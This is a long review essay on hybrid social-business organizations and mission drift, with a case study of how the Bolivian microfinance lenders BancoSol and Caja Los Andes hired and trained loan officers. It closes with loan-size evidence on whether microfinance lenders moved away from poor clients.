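# Hybrid organizations with two missions and the evidence on mission drift

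## What a hybrid organization is and what counts as mission drift

A hybrid organization combines identities, forms or logics that do not conventionally go together. Management scholars have focused most on hybrids that pair a social mission with a business, which many writers call social enterprises. Examples include fair trade retailers, companies that hire long-term unemployed people in order to train them, and microfinance institutions, which make small loans to people whom ordinary banks do not serve. Battilana (2018), in *Cracking the organizational challenge of pursuing joint social and financial goals*, traces this mixture back centuries, to cooperatives, hospitals and universities, although the phrase "social entrepreneurship" came into general use only in the 1980s and 1990s.

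Mission drift is a process in which an organization moves away from its main purpose, whether or not its stated mission changes. In hybrids, the usual fear is that the business will crowd out the social purpose. Legrand and Forgues (2026) observe in *The Cost of Values* that outsiders rarely question a hybrid's moral standing as long as it avoids drift.

Battilana and colleagues, in the *Stanford Social Innovation Review* (2012), describe a hybrid organization called Hot Bread Kitchen, a New York City bakery whose employees were mostly immigrant women on low incomes. They baked breads inspired by their home countries while learning skills that could lead to management posts in the food industry, and bread sales paid for the training.

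The bakery combined two institutional logics, which are shared sets of beliefs and rules about which goals are proper and how people should pursue them. Under the commercial logic, a trainee who burns a tray of loaves is a cost, while under the social welfare logic, training her is the bakery's purpose. As a hypothetical example of mission drift, suppose the managers noticed that experienced bakers worked much faster and filled each vacancy with one. After some years, the city would have a good bakery with hardly any trainees, even though nobody had voted to end the training and the website could still describe it.

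### Charities that trade and companies that give

Most charities that sell things and companies that do good works are not hybrids. A museum that closed its gift shop would be poorer but still a museum, and a bank that cancelled its volunteering day would carry on as before. But if Hot Bread Kitchen stopped making bread, its training would end too. Battilana similarly distinguishes social enterprises, which usually pursue both social and financial goals from their founding, from organizations that add a social or financial goal to some other primary activity.

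In *Social Enterprise in the United States*, Dennis Young, a scholar of nonprofit organizations, reserves the word "hybrid" for organizations that hold both business and social aims. He distinguishes them from the corporate philanthropist, a business whose giving serves its business aims, and the social purpose organization, for which commerce is only a means to a social end. By this stricter definition, Hot Bread Kitchen might count as a social purpose organization. The distinction affects what counts as drift. If commerce is only a means, any loss of social benefit for the sake of revenue is a failure, but an organization that holds both aims may give up some of one for some of the other and still be doing what it set out to do.

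Mobile School, a Belgian nonprofit, is a borderline case. It brings educational materials to children who live on the streets and cannot pay, so its founder, Arnoud Raskin, started a consulting firm, Streetwize, whose earnings support the school. The Stanford Social Innovation Review article treats the pair as a hybrid with separate customers and beneficiaries. Raskin saw a risk that the two organizations would become disconnected, which would leave a charity and a separate consultancy in which the charity's board members held shares.

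### Money and conformity

Scholars give two main accounts of why hybrids drift. The resource dependence account, which goes back to Pfeffer and Salancik's *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), holds that an organization needs resources controlled by other people, who have expectations about what it does in return. Grimes, Williams and Zhao, in *Anchors Aweigh* (2019), give the example of universities, which answer to regulators, accreditors, ranking agencies, journals and students. When these groups want different things, staff tend to turn their attention to whoever controls the largest share of the resources. On this account, a hybrid funded by sales or investors' capital will lean toward customers and investors, and one funded by grants will lean toward donors.

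The law adds to the problem, because in most countries founders have had to choose between a nonprofit and a company. A nonprofit cannot sell ownership stakes to investors, and a company cannot offer donors the tax benefits that a charity can. Founders are therefore partly choosing whether to depend on donors or investors, before they know what they will need. Some try to use both forms. Embrace, which developed a low-cost incubator for premature babies, began as a nonprofit and then created a company to raise capital. The nonprofit held shares in the company to keep some control over it.

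The institutional account attributes the pressure to people's expectations. Laws, industry norms and funders still treat an organization as either a business or a charity. An organization that copies one of these established models gains legitimacy, while a hybrid has to explain itself to everyone. In the collection *Social Enterprises* (2012), edited by Gidron and Hasenfeld, Galaskiewicz and Barringer argue that audiences think in distinct categories and have trouble placing an organization that fits more than one. McInerney's chapter follows NPower, a New York nonprofit that gave other nonprofits technical help and worked closely with consulting firms and venture capitalists. Its practices won it easy acceptance among businesses but put its standing among nonprofits at risk.

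If money drives drift, a change of funder should precede a change of practice. If conformity drives it, a hybrid may come to resemble an ordinary bank or charity even when no funder has asked for that. The evidence often fits both accounts. Garrow and Hasenfeld, also in *Social Enterprises*, studied American organizations that offer work and training to people with barriers to employment, and found that greater exposure to the market logic made an organization more likely to treat its clients as commodities. But an organization more exposed to the market logic probably also depends more on sales, so the finding does not show which of the two was responsible. A more recent paper, *Micro Foundations of Mission Drift*, examines the emotions and habits of thought of individual staff. It suggests, in propositions that have yet to be tested, that small reactions to events add up to a shift that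 no one chose.

### Is an even balance stable?

Both accounts suggest that a position between business and nonprofit is hard to hold. In *The State of Theory and Research on Social Enterprises* (2012), Young compared the social enterprise to an object on a hill between two valleys. The valleys are the ordinary business and the ordinary nonprofit, which have both had a long time to develop arrangements that keep an organization where it is. If the hill has a sharp peak, the slightest push sends the social enterprise down one side or the other, but if the top is a plateau, only a large push is dangerous. Young left the shape of the top open, but expected that social enterprises would tend to roll down over time because organizations need stability.

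The picture of the hill is useful, but it is hard to refute while the hill's shape is unknown, because one can always say afterwards that a hybrid that lasted was on a plateau and one that failed was on a peak. The picture also has only one dimension. A hybrid can adopt some practices whole from business and others whole from charity, which is called selective coupling. A hybrid that does this has no single position between the valleys.

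Young's critics can also reply that markets constrain choices without dictating them. Curtis Child's chapter in *Social Enterprises* describes a family-owned company that imported coffee and ran several coffee shops. Selling more fair trade coffee sometimes helped profits, because customers cared about it. When it didn't, the owners' commitment to the growers, which a visit and a meeting had strengthened, led the company to keep to its social mission despite market pressure. The case shows that owners can resist pressure to drift, but it is only one independent company with no outside shareholders, so the resource dependence account can easily explain it.

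Young's later paper with Kim, *Can social enterprises remain sustainable and mission-focused?* (2015), drew on theories of resilience and three American cases. It concluded that governance, financial incentives, spare resources and leadership all influence whether a social enterprise stays true to its form. On that view, the risk of drift depends partly on how founders set up the enterprise.

How much conflict a hybrid faces depends partly on what it combines. In *Multiple Institutional Logics in Organizations*, Besharov and Smith (2014) try to explain why some studies of mixed organizations report constant conflict and others report hardly any. They classify hybrids by how central both logics are to the organization's work and how compatible the logics are, meaning how far they call for the same actions. When both logics are central, the organization is "contested" if they clash, with extensive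 conflict, and "aligned" if they agree, with little conflict. When one logic governs the core work and the other is peripheral, the organization is "estranged" if they clash and "dominant" if they agree.

Compatibility depends heavily on whether the logics disagree about ends or only about means. Two managers who both want the trainees to find good jobs can argue about the timetable without much harm. If one of them thinks the bakery exists to sell bread, they disagree about its purpose. Capo and colleagues (2025) report in *The U-shaped effect of logic multiplicity on organizational performance* that research generally finds conflict over goals to be harsh and damaging to performance, while the evidence on conflict over means is mixed. Full compatibility seems to be rare. Over ten years, Battilana interviewed founders and staff of hundreds of social enterprises, nonprofits and companies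 that combine social and financial goals, and the vast majority said these goals did not always align.

An organization can also move from one of Besharov and Smith's types to another, and in *Reflections on the 2024 AMR Decade Award* (2025) they note that research has since paid more attention to such changes. In their terms, drift would be a loss of centrality, in which one logic becomes peripheral to the organization's work. A contested hybrid that drifts may have less internal conflict, because fewer people remain to argue for that logic. A lack of conflict could therefore mean either that managers have reconciled the two missions or that they have dropped one.

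### Why drift is hard to identify

Missions sometimes change for good reasons. The people an organization served may no longer need it, or the organization may find a better way to help them. Grimes (2019), writing in *Barron's* for investors, called it "a lazy and often false assumption" that new directions must damage an organization.

The opposite case, in which practice changes while the mission statement stays the same, is at least as common. Before the financial crisis of 2008, J.P. Morgan Chase and the insurer AIG had mission statements that included integrity, and Lehman Brothers professed an "unwavering" commitment to its customers and shareholders. An observer could have learned nothing from these statements about the risks the firms were taking. Researchers therefore look for signs of drift in what organizations do, but those signs are ambiguous too. A microfinance lender's average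 loan size, for instance, may rise because the lender has turned to richer clients or because its existing clients now run bigger businesses.

A hybrid can also drift toward its social mission. If Hot Bread Kitchen had kept every trainee for as long as she liked and sold its bread below cost, it might have run out of money while its staff still felt they were honouring the mission. Organizations that fail this way tend to be remembered as business failures, and researchers who look for drift among surviving hybrids will miss them. The visible cases are mostly ones in which commercial goals prevailed, which may make drift look more one-directional than it is.

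### The dispute over defining drift

Grimes and colleagues tried to develop "mission drift", a loosely used criticism, into a theory that would cover all organizations. They define it as a discontinuity that outsiders perceive between what an organization does and its image, which is what those outsiders consider central and distinctive about it.

Their model starts from values-based complexity, their term for the many changing and often conflicting values in and around any organization. This complexity pushes the organization into actions that do not match its past pattern. If leaders pay close and open-minded attention to their surroundings, the new actions will be coordinated, as when the oil company Shell used scenario planning to prepare for shifts in cultural values. Otherwise, members improvise separately. Whether the changes reach the core of the business depends on how much freedom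 leaders have in spending, and the predicted effect is U-shaped. Changes stay at the edges when leaders have moderate freedom but reach the core when they have very little, because the organization follows its funders, or a great deal, because it grows undisciplined. If the model is right, wealth does not protect an organization from drift. America Online, for example, had a soaring share price that let its chief executive buy Time Warner for $165 billion, which changed the core of its business.

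Audiences then judge whether the organization still seems authentic and whether it seems responsive to a changing world, and these two judgments can vary independently. Coordinated change looks more authentic because people see it as a deliberate extension of the old identity. When Google went into robotics and biotechnology, far from organizing the world's information, observers saw the company as enterprising. Change at the core looks more responsive than small adjustments. Netflix gained by making its own programmes, while the clothing company Liz Claiborne responded to the decline of formal office wear with piecemeal changes and lost ground.

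When people judge a change in an organization unfavourably, the organization responds with "mission work". It first tries to manage impressions by playing the change down, justifying it, or describing itself more broadly, as Tesla did when it dropped "Motors" from its name. If that fails, it changes its governance by tightening control or by separating the activity that doesn't fit its mission, as Disney did when it released films for adults under the name Touchstone.

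This work is conceptual, so the examples illustrate the propositions but do not test them. Because the outcomes were already known, it is easy to call Netflix responsive and Liz Claiborne unresponsive. A more serious problem, for anyone who cares about the people a hybrid serves, is that the definition makes drift depend on what the audience perceives. By that definition, a lender that abandons the poor without its audience noticing has not drifted, and one that is caught can undo its drift by describing itself in vaguer terms.

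Varendh-Mansson, Wry and Szafarz (2020) make the main published objection in *Anchors Aweigh?*. They argue that researchers need a theory of "mission" before they can theorize "drift", and that the model rests on an unstated assumption that each organization has a single, clear purpose. They distinguish singular missions from segregated ones, which an organization pursues in separate units, and integrated ones, which it tries to combine. Drift is fairly easy to see when the mission is singular. In a segregated organization, one group may see a change as on-mission while another sees it as a betrayal. An integrated organization may have no fixed point from which to measure drift. For example, a nanotechnology start-up that does more basic science could be drifting away from commerce or investing in its commercial future, and how an observer interprets the change depends on their theory of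 how the two goals fit together.

Some of the model's predictions may then reverse. Conflicting values, which are supposed to cause drift, may instead prevent it in a hybrid, because people who care about each goal keep the other from taking over. Deliberate change may be punished more harshly than accidental change because it breaches expectations more visibly. Studies of organizational survival find that changes to the core raise the risk of failure, whatever audiences think of them. Varendh-Mansson and colleagues also object that the model does not clearly separate drift from ordinary strategic change. Earlier writers used "drift" to mean a slow, unintended change that people often recognize only in retrospect.

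In *Beyond hybridity* (2020), Grimes, Williams and Zhao replied that their article had already dealt with the main criticism, and that hybrids need no separate theory because all organizations have complex values. They may be right that no separate theory is needed, but someone studying a lender with two missions still has to say which mission has weakened and against what baseline, and outsiders' perceptions will not settle that. Their warning that a departure from the past is not in itself a fault still holds.

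### Judging a case

Anyone who claims that an organization has drifted first needs to establish what it promised and to whom. Founding documents and early practice are better evidence of this than the current mission statement, which managers may have rewritten to fit what they now do. If the organization promised two things, that includes both promises and anything the organization said about which would take priority if they conflicted.

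Evidence of mission drift also depends on what was measured. An organization can measure its revenue in a standard unit every month, but it has no such measure for a trainee's prospects. People rewarded for a measurable task tend to neglect one that is hard to measure, which economists call the multitask problem. Researchers have a similar difficulty because they may have ten years of accounts but only a proxy for social benefit.

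It also matters what changed in practice, and when. A shift that follows the arrival of new investors suggests dependence on money as the cause, but a shift that began before they arrived must have another cause. The pattern may also have an explanation other than drift. A bakery with fewer trainees than it had five years ago may have given up on them, or the women it used to train may now be able to find better jobs elsewhere.

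## BancoSol and Caja Los Andes: hiring and training in Bolivian microfinance

In the 1990s two non-profit lending programmes in Bolivia turned into regulated financial companies. The first, PRODEM, gave rise to Banco Solidario (BancoSol), which opened as a private commercial bank in February 1992. UNEP FI, the United Nations programme that works with banks on sustainability, lists it as the world's first regulated microfinance bank. Three years later a second non-profit, Procrédito, passed its loans to a new company called Caja Los Andes. Reinsch, Azevedo and colleagues report in *Caja Los Andes (Bolivia) diversifies into rural lending* that the new company began to lend to farmers and villagers almost at once, although the loans were all in cities and the programme was only three years old.

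Becoming a regulated lender changed whom these organizations depended on. A non-profit lends what donors and other funders provide, while a bank can also lend out the public's savings but then has to satisfy depositors, shareholders and a government supervisor. If the resource dependence account is right, a lender should start to prefer larger and safer customers when it makes this change.

BancoSol's average loan grew after 1992. *The challenge of growth for microfinance organizations* (1996) examined why and concluded that BancoSol had not drifted. It was still making small loans to very small businesses, and a rising average can reflect growth in clients' businesses. By then BancoSol had more clients than any other microfinance organization in Latin America, including poor people who could never have expected a loan from an ordinary bank. Four years is too short to reveal a slow change,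 but the finding counts against the idea that private capital immediately shifts a lender away from the poor.

The same paper also describes a different strain at BancoSol. The bank was opening branches and adding staff quickly, which held back productivity, and formal structures were replacing the informal culture it had inherited from PRODEM. The best-known research on the two lenders concerns their internal organization, especially their loan officers.

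### Staffing a new occupation

When commercial microfinance began, nobody had experience as a commercial microfinance loan officer. Ruvinsky, in a short article for the *Stanford Social Innovation Review*, describes politically radical social workers working in a bank and bankers holding meetings in a crowded public market, which neither group had expected to do.

Loan officers needed some of what each group knew. Neill (2010) describes an officer's typical day in *Does meaning come from excellent execution or excellent execution from shared mission*. The officer spent the morning in the markets getting to know stallholders and traders, and the afternoon visiting particular people at home or at work. Late in the afternoon, the officer visited customers who had fallen behind on their payments, then returned to the office in the evening to prepare and approve the paperwork. Customers wanted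 to borrow less than $1,000 and had no security a bank would accept, so the lending decision depended heavily on the officer's judgment of the person.

In *Building sustainable hybrid organizations* (2010), Battilana and Dorado compared how the two lenders filled these posts. They chose them because both were pioneers. Neither lender had what the article calls a "ready-to-wear" model for handling the tensions between banking and development work, so each had to invent one.

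BancoSol hired experienced loan officers from commercial banks and experienced social workers from charities, expecting the bankers to bring financial skill and the social workers to bring the right attitude toward poor customers. Early training concentrated on mission and values. Neill, who heard Battilana present the research at a seminar in January 2010, recalls that BancoSol's chief executive regularly told staff that they were doing "the most important work in Bolivia".

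Los Andes hired new university graduates with almost no professional experience. It trained them at length in making loans, with an emphasis on following a strict procedure. Battilana calls this the "blank slate" approach and explains it as an attempt to avoid clashes between people who already thought of themselves as bankers or social workers.

Los Andes also had every employee and every unit handle both the social and the commercial side of lending. It rewarded staff for the combined activity and had no separate incentive schemes for social and commercial results. A microfinance lender can do this more easily than most hybrids because its customers are also the people it exists to help. A Los Andes loan to a market trader was both the product and the social service, whereas selling bread and teaching trainees were separate activities at Hot Bread Kitchen.

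Battilana states that the loan serves the mission only as long as the lender does not put profit ahead of the client's well-being. Under an incentive based on repayment, a trader who sells her sewing machine to meet the last instalment would still count as a success.

### How BancoSol's staff divided

Battilana and Dorado's explanation starts with what recruits already believe about good work. Suppose a vegetable seller has missed two payments because her son was ill. A BancoSol recruit who used to be a banker would probably think that if the lender excuses her, the whole market will soon fall behind on its loans. A former social worker would probably think that pressing her now could ruin the business the loan was meant to build. Each has a respectable reason, learned in an earlier job and approved by colleagues there.

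Training in the mission doesn't resolve disagreements between a banker and a social worker, since both can say they are serving the poor. The banker means that the lender must survive to help the next customer, while the social worker means helping this one. Without an agreed procedure, they argue about the case, and after enough such cases the arguments become personal.

According to Neill, the bankers at BancoSol came to regard the social workers as unprofessional "idiots" who knew nothing of commercial reality, while the social workers thought the bankers could not deal with customers as people. Staff seem to have identified more with their own camp than with BancoSol. Neill's notes are a listener's summary and may exaggerate the insults, but Battilana herself later described how the two lenders' mixture of aims led to personal conflict between former social workers and former bankers.

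This outcome is odd given BancoSol's original aims. The Open University's *A story of changing the rules* quotes a recollection of the bank's early culture, in which staff were to treat poor people as clients and be neither "paternalistic" nor "stonefaced", the only two ways poor people had been treated in Bolivia until then. BancoSol then recruited from the two occupations most likely to have taught people to behave in those ways. The founders presumably hoped that each group would moderate the other.

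New loan officers at Los Andes had no earlier profession to defend. When a borrower missed her payments, they and their colleagues knew what the procedure required. They came to take pride in doing the job well by that shared standard, and in Los Andes itself. Battilana and Dorado call this a common organizational identity, and they argue that a new kind of hybrid needs one that balances its logics. The reason, according to a summary of *Building Sustainable Hybrid Organizations* on a microfinance website, is that subgroups with rival identities are less likely to form where such an identity exists. Battilana and Dorado see hiring and socialization, the training and rewards through which newcomers learn an organization's values, as the crucial early tools.

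This argument is surprising because BancoSol talked more about its mission than Caja Los Andes did, yet had more trouble holding its two purposes together. On this reading, talking about ends leaves staff free to disagree about means, while agreement about means can grow into loyalty to the whole organization. That fits poorly with the usual finding that conflict over ends is more destructive than conflict over means. Both could be true if BancoSol's staff agreed on the ends only in words, and arguments over late payments revealed how little they agreed.

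Neill's general lesson for managers is that meaning comes from excellent work, not speeches, but two lenders are too few to support such a broad rule. Other hybrids have hired both social and commercial specialists and continued to function. Battilana cites an American natural foods retailer whose shop-floor staff included both "idealists" and "capitalists". The company preferred to promote managers who held both sets of values, and these managers helped each side accept the other's concerns. French enterprises that train unemployed people have kept social workers and production supervisors in separate roles but brought them together in regular meetings about trade-offs, called "spaces of negotiation". BancoSol's mistake may have been to hire two kinds of specialist without giving anyone the job of mediating between them.

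### The limits of training beginners

Battilana and Dorado conclude that hiring and socialization like that at Los Andes can reduce the tension between logics only to a limited extent. Battilana points out in a later essay that recruits without experience do not know how to do the work. A lender that hires graduates must teach each of them to judge borrowers, and their mistakes are expensive until they learn. This approach probably suits steady growth better than rapid branch expansion.

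A deeper problem is that graduates who learn to take pride in sound lending have a strong reason to keep arrears low and files in order, but a weaker reason to notice that the average borrower is no longer poor. A loan to a prosperous shopkeeper can meet the lending procedure's requirements as well as a loan to a street vendor, and perhaps better, because the shopkeeper is easier to assess and less likely to miss a payment.

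The staff at Los Andes may have worked together peacefully because they combined the two logics in a new identity, as Battilana and Dorado believe, or because that identity came mostly from banking and few people were left inside to object. Kent and Dacin similarly argue in *Bankers at the Gate* that, as microfinance borrowed from commercial banking, the logic of banking increasingly displaced that of relieving poverty across the industry. They do not single out Los Andes, but if its procedures became a model for most commercial microfinance, as Neill reports, then the company is part of the history they describe, and its influence alone is not evidence that its social purpose survived.

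To choose between the interpretations, we would need to know whether Los Andes kept lending to people as poor as its first borrowers, because its staff could have worked together harmoniously either way.

### Group loans, individual loans and a crowded market

The comparison has another weakness, which is that BancoSol and Los Andes differed in much more than their recruits.

| | BancoSol | Caja Los Andes |
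|---|---|---|
| Non-profit parent | PRODEM | Procrédito |
| Start as a regulated lender | 1992 | 1995 |
| Main type of loan in the 1990s | To groups whose members guaranteed one another | To individuals |
| Loan officers' background | Banking or social work | Recent graduates |
| Emphasis of early training | Mission and values | Lending procedures |
| Fortunes around 2000 | Declining performance | Good performance in a recession |

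The type of loan matters most. In group lending, several borrowers sign together and each is liable for the others' debts. The borrowers do part of the lender's work by choosing one another and pressing one another to pay. In individual lending, the loan officer has to assess each business and household and collect from each.

These methods work differently in bad times. Suppose five traders borrow $200 each as a group, and the lender will lend to any of them again only if it recovers the full $1,000. If one trader cannot pay, the other four must pay $250 each. If two cannot pay, the remaining three must pay about $333 each. In general, when *k* members out of *n* cannot pay and each owed *L*, every remaining member must pay *nL*/(*n* − *k*). They will do so only if this is less than *V*, the value they place on being able to borrow again.

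If *V* is $300, the group covers a single failure and the lender loses nothing, whereas an individual lender with the same five customers would lose $200. After two failures, however, the three healthy traders are better off not repaying, so the group lender loses $1,000, compared with $400 for the individual lender. Joint liability therefore protects a lender well against isolated failures but poorly in a recession, when many customers get into trouble together.

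Competition makes the group even more fragile. If a second lender opens nearby, being shut out by the first one hurts less, so *V* falls. If it falls to $240, the group can't survive even one member's failure to repay, although a trader who owes only her own $200 would still repay. The strongest traders, who keep covering for others, also have a reason to leave the group for a lender that assesses borrowers individually.

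Reinsch and colleagues describe Bolivia's microfinance market at the end of the 1990s as highly competitive, and a difficult recession began in 1999. They report that Caja Los Andes performed well despite the recession. At BancoSol, a combination of external and internal causes had damaged performance by mid-2000, according to *Banco Solidario S.A* (2005), a Spanish-language case study. Both lenders worked in the same economy, so the recession alone cannot explain why Los Andes did better. The difference could be explained if the recession affected the lenders' two types of loan differently, even if all their loan officers had the same training.

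The type of loan may also have influenced hiring. Loan officers who organize borrowers into groups and run their meetings need skills that social workers already have, whereas a graduate can learn from a manual how to estimate a trader's income from a morning at her stall. If the lending method partly determined who was hired, it may also explain some of the results attributed to recruitment.

Timing and growth also complicate the comparison. BancoSol had to find staff in 1992 with no example to follow, while the managers of Los Andes had three years to observe BancoSol. BancoSol was also very large for a new institution. A bank that grows that quickly may develop factions whatever its recruits did before, because newcomers arrive faster than it can integrate them.

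None of these rival explanations rules out the hiring explanation, because none explains why bankers and social workers despised each other. Joint liability, for example, can explain the unpaid loans but not the hostility. Most plausibly, BancoSol's recruitment caused much of the hostility, and its lending method caused much of the damage when the economy worsened. Each problem would have made the other worse, because arrears were what the two groups disagreed about, and a divided staff would have been slow to agree on a response.

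A comparison with other Bolivian lenders of the period could separate these causes, because those lenders combined the same features differently. FIE, then still a non-profit, lent to individuals in cities as Los Andes did, while PRODEM and another non-profit, Sartawi, lent to groups in the countryside. If lenders that hired specialists had divided staffs regardless of the type of loan they made, the case that hiring caused the divisions would be much stronger. Comparing branches of a single lender would also help, since they share a loan contract and founders but differ in their mix of recruits.

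*Organizing logic multiplicity in hybrid organizations* (Pinz, 2024) comes closest to such a test. It compares seven non-profit microfinance organizations in Bolivia and seven in Peru. It also points to organizational culture, proposing that a hybrid is more stable when its culture aligns diverse demands. Because the study covers fourteen organizations, the result is less likely to depend on the peculiarities of one founder or one legal form. But it is still a proposal drawn from case studies, and a culture that aligns people could be a result of stability as well as a cause.

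### Recovery and later history

BancoSol's later record suggests that Neill was too final in writing that the bank never reconciled its two camps and had to make major structural changes. Kurt Koenigsfest became chief executive in April 2000, and *Banco Solidario S.A* (Caballero, Melgarejo and Ogliastri, 2016) describes the next four years as a recovery from both the economic shocks of the late 1990s and the bank's own problems. By 2004 BancoSol had earned a rating as the best institution in the Bolivian financial system, so any harm from its first recruits was not permanent. This is consistent with Battilana and Dorado's claim that hiring and socialization are *early* levers, since an organization that has used them badly may still have others.

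In Triodos Investment Management's *History of BancoSol*, Koenigsfest says that the bank, with some 3,000 employees and 110 full branches, wanted people who were personable and understood the market and its clients' needs. Those are qualities of a microfinance loan officer, and by then some people had long experience in that job. This suggests that the choice between hiring bankers and social workers or training beginners was sharpest in the first years, before anyone could hire experienced staff from another microfinance lender.

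In January 2005 Los Andes gave up its licence as a private financial fund, a Bolivian category for smaller regulated lenders, and became a full bank named Banco Los Andes ProCredit. Around that time, close to 10% of its loans were still in rural areas and farming. This is some evidence that staff devoted to procedure could apply it to customers who were harder to serve. It is weaker evidence that the lender reached poorer customers, because a farmer with land and cattle may be better off than a street trader in La Paz.

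BancoSol still specializes in small enterprises and, according to its UNEP FI profile, serves more than one million entrepreneurs. Its *Memoria Anual 2023* (2023) is its second report to combine financial and social results. The report has chapters on financial inclusion, financial education and the carbon footprint of the bank's loans, and includes a statement from an independent verifier. More recently, BancoSol has prepared a prospectus for social bonds called *Avanza Mujer*, roughly "women, move forward". The prospectus lists the operations the bank may legally carry out, including credit cards, trusts, safe-deposit boxes and leasing.

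A bank with that range of services can serve a vegetable seller as she grows richer, and it can also serve people who were never poor. The number of entrepreneurs among BancoSol's clients therefore does not show whether the bank still serves people as poor as those it served in 1996.

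## Have microfinance lenders moved away from poor clients? Evidence from loan data

Two works published in 1996 drew opposite conclusions from the growth in BancoSol's average loan size. *The challenge of growth for microfinance organizations* found no mission drift. Mosley argued that the bank had turned to richer clients to support itself, according to Armendáriz and Szafarz's summary in *On Mission Drift in Microfinance Institutions* (2011). Researchers have since looked for drift among hundreds and sometimes thousands of lenders, mostly using the same measure, and they still disagree.

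Average loan size, the total that clients owe divided by the number of clients, is an approximate measure of depth of outreach, meaning how poor a lender's clients are. Poorer people generally ask for smaller loans, and lenders hesitate to risk large ones on them. Reichert (2016), in *A meta-analysis examining the nature of trade-offs in microfinance*, says the measure is also popular because lenders already have the figures. A survey of clients' incomes would be a better guide but would cost far more.

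The measure does carry some information. In 2019 Mersland and others compared lenders' mission statements with their practice and found that lenders that claimed to fight poverty made significantly smaller loans, according to *The Relationship Between Microfinance Mission Drift and Financial Returns to Stakeholders* (Serrano-Cinca, Fuertes-Callén and Cuéllar-Fernández, 2022). But a change in one lender's average is harder to interpret than a difference between two lenders.

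### Three ways to reach the same average

Suppose a lender has 100 clients who each owe $100. Its average loan can rise to $250 in at least three ways.

| What changes | Clients | Total lent | Average loan | Original clients still served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 100 | $10,000 | $100 | 100 |
| Every client's loan grows to $250 | 100 | $25,000 | $250 | 100 |
| 20 richer clients join, owing $1,000 each | 120 | $30,000 | $250 | 100 |
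| 50 richer clients, owing $400 each, replace 50 of the originals | 100 | $25,000 | $250 | 50 |

Progressive lending means giving larger loans to existing clients who repay on time. Cross-subsidy means taking on richer clients and using the profit to serve poorer ones. Armendáriz and Szafarz regard both as consistent with a social mission. They reserve "mission drift" for a lender that finds richer clients profitable and crowds out the poor, as in the last row. The row with 20 new clients is ambiguous, because it counts as cross-subsidy only if the profit on the large loans goes toward the small ones. If shareholders take the profit, poor clients have neither lost nor gained loans.

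Other simple statistics don't solve the problem. The median loan stays at $100 when the 20 richer clients join, but it rises to $250 both when the original clients borrow more and when half of them leave. The average loan to new clients is even more misleading in this example, because it would be $1,000 when the richer clients join, which is harmless, and only $400 when half of the original clients leave, which is drift.

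A lender's average loan can also shrink while it serves fewer poor people. McIntosh and Wydick argued in 2005 that competition makes it harder for lenders to use profits from richer clients to subsidize loans to poorer ones. Suppose a lender has 100 poor clients who owe $100 each and 20 richer clients who owe $1,000 each, for an average of $250. If a rival wins over the richer clients, the lender loses the interest they paid and can afford to keep only 60 of its poor clients. Its average loan drops to $100, which looks like a return to the mission, but 40 poor people can no longer borrow.

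Armendáriz and Szafarz also question the usual explanation of drift, which is that small loans cost too much to administer. They model a lender that has a fixed amount of capital and wants to reach as many people as possible. Each poor client uses up a loan, which can be tiny, and an administrative cost *γ*₁. Each richer client uses up a loan of at least *s* and a lower administrative cost *γ*₂. The lender will prefer richer clients only if

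*γ*₂ + *s* < *γ*₁.

If a richer client needs at least $400 and costs $20 to administer, the lender would turn away a poor client only if she cost more than $420. A lender with this aim would therefore rarely stop serving poor clients because of administrative costs alone.

The result changes if richer clients bring in more than they cost. A lender that cares only about the poor will then serve richer people as a sideline, and its loan book may look just like that of a lender that has lost interest in the poor. Similarly, a lender that already serves all the poor people within reach can grow only by lending to the better off. For someone studying hybrids, the model's main limitation is that it fixes the lender's aim in advance, so it can't account for new investors who may change that aim.

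Armendáriz and Szafarz show how much geography can distort comparisons of loan size. Among ten of the world's largest microfinance institutions in 2007, the four that advertised poverty reduction as their main mission had an average loan of about $175, compared with $1,065 for the other six. All four were in Asia, while three of the other six were in Latin America, where incomes were much higher. As a share of income per head, using figures for 2006, the averages were much closer, at 25% and 35%.

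### Leading lenders around 2002

*Financial Performance and Outreach* (Cull, Demirgüç-Kunt and Morduch, 2007) was an early international comparison of microfinance lenders. It used one year of data, from between 1999 and 2002, for each of 124 lenders in 49 countries, and sorted them by lending method. These methods included lending to solidarity groups, whose members borrow jointly as BancoSol's early clients did, and village banking, in which each branch is a single large group that partly governs itself.

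| | Individual loans | Solidarity groups | Village banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of lenders | 56 | 48 | 20 |
| Average loan | $1,220 | $431 | $149 |
| Average loan relative to national income per head | 1.01 | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| Average loan relative to income per head of the poorest fifth | 4.80 | 1.63 | 0.63 |
| Women among borrowers | 46% | 75% | 88% |
| Return on assets | 1% | −5% | −8% |
| Subsidies as a share of funding | 11% | 28% | Over a third |

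Across the types of lender in the table, those that reached the poorest people lost the most money and needed the most help, which suggests a trade-off, but the pattern was different within each type. Cull and colleagues measured financial self-sufficiency as revenue divided by costs, after adjusting for subsidies and inflation. Among lenders to individuals, the more self-sufficient ones made smaller loans and lent to more women. Among group lenders and village banks, self-sufficiency had no significant link with loan size.

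Larger lenders made larger loans, and women were a smaller share of their borrowers, whether they lent to individuals or through solidarity groups. Among lenders to individuals, older ones also made larger loans relative to the incomes of the poorest fifth. Lenders may have made larger loans to reduce their costs. For individual loans, the cost per dollar lent fell as loan size rose, up to two or three times national income per head. For solidarity group loans, it stopped falling at slightly more than national income per head.

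This evidence cannot establish drift, because it contains only one observation of each lender. A lender that was 15 years old in 2002 may have made large loans from the start, or its original clients may have prospered and taken larger loans. Cull and colleagues acknowledge that such data are "not ideal" for a question about change over time. The lenders they studied were also not typical, because they had committed to financial self-sufficiency and opened their accounts to scrutiny. Cull and colleagues expected the trade-offs to be starker among other lenders.

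### Rated lenders from 1998 to 2008

Observing change requires data on the same lenders over several years. *Microfinance Mission Drift?* (Mersland and Strøm, 2010) uses such data for 379 lenders in 74 countries, covering 1998 to 2008. The data came from rating agencies, which usually collected four years of accounts when they visited a lender.

In the loan data, average loan size did not rise across the industry. Adjusted for purchasing power, it was 2.2% lower in 2007 than in 1999, even though income per head in developing countries nearly doubled between 1998 and 2008. Older lenders did not make larger loans than younger ones either. If the whole industry had been abandoning the poor for richer clients, average loan size should have risen both over time and with the age of the lender.

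But the agencies rated different lenders in different years. Mersland and Strøm note that the average may have stayed flat because lenders with smaller loans entered the data later. In that case, many lenders could have moved toward richer clients without changing the average. Four years is also a short time to detect a gradual change.

Their other measures are mixed. The share of lenders that deliberately favored women fell by 35% between 2001 and 2007, which would normally count as a sign of drift. They also report a shift toward the countryside, but their scoring makes this doubtful. A lender scored 1 if it worked mainly in cities, 2 if it worked mainly in rural areas and 3 if it did both. They took a rising average as a move toward rural clients, but the average would also rise if a rural lender began lending in cities.

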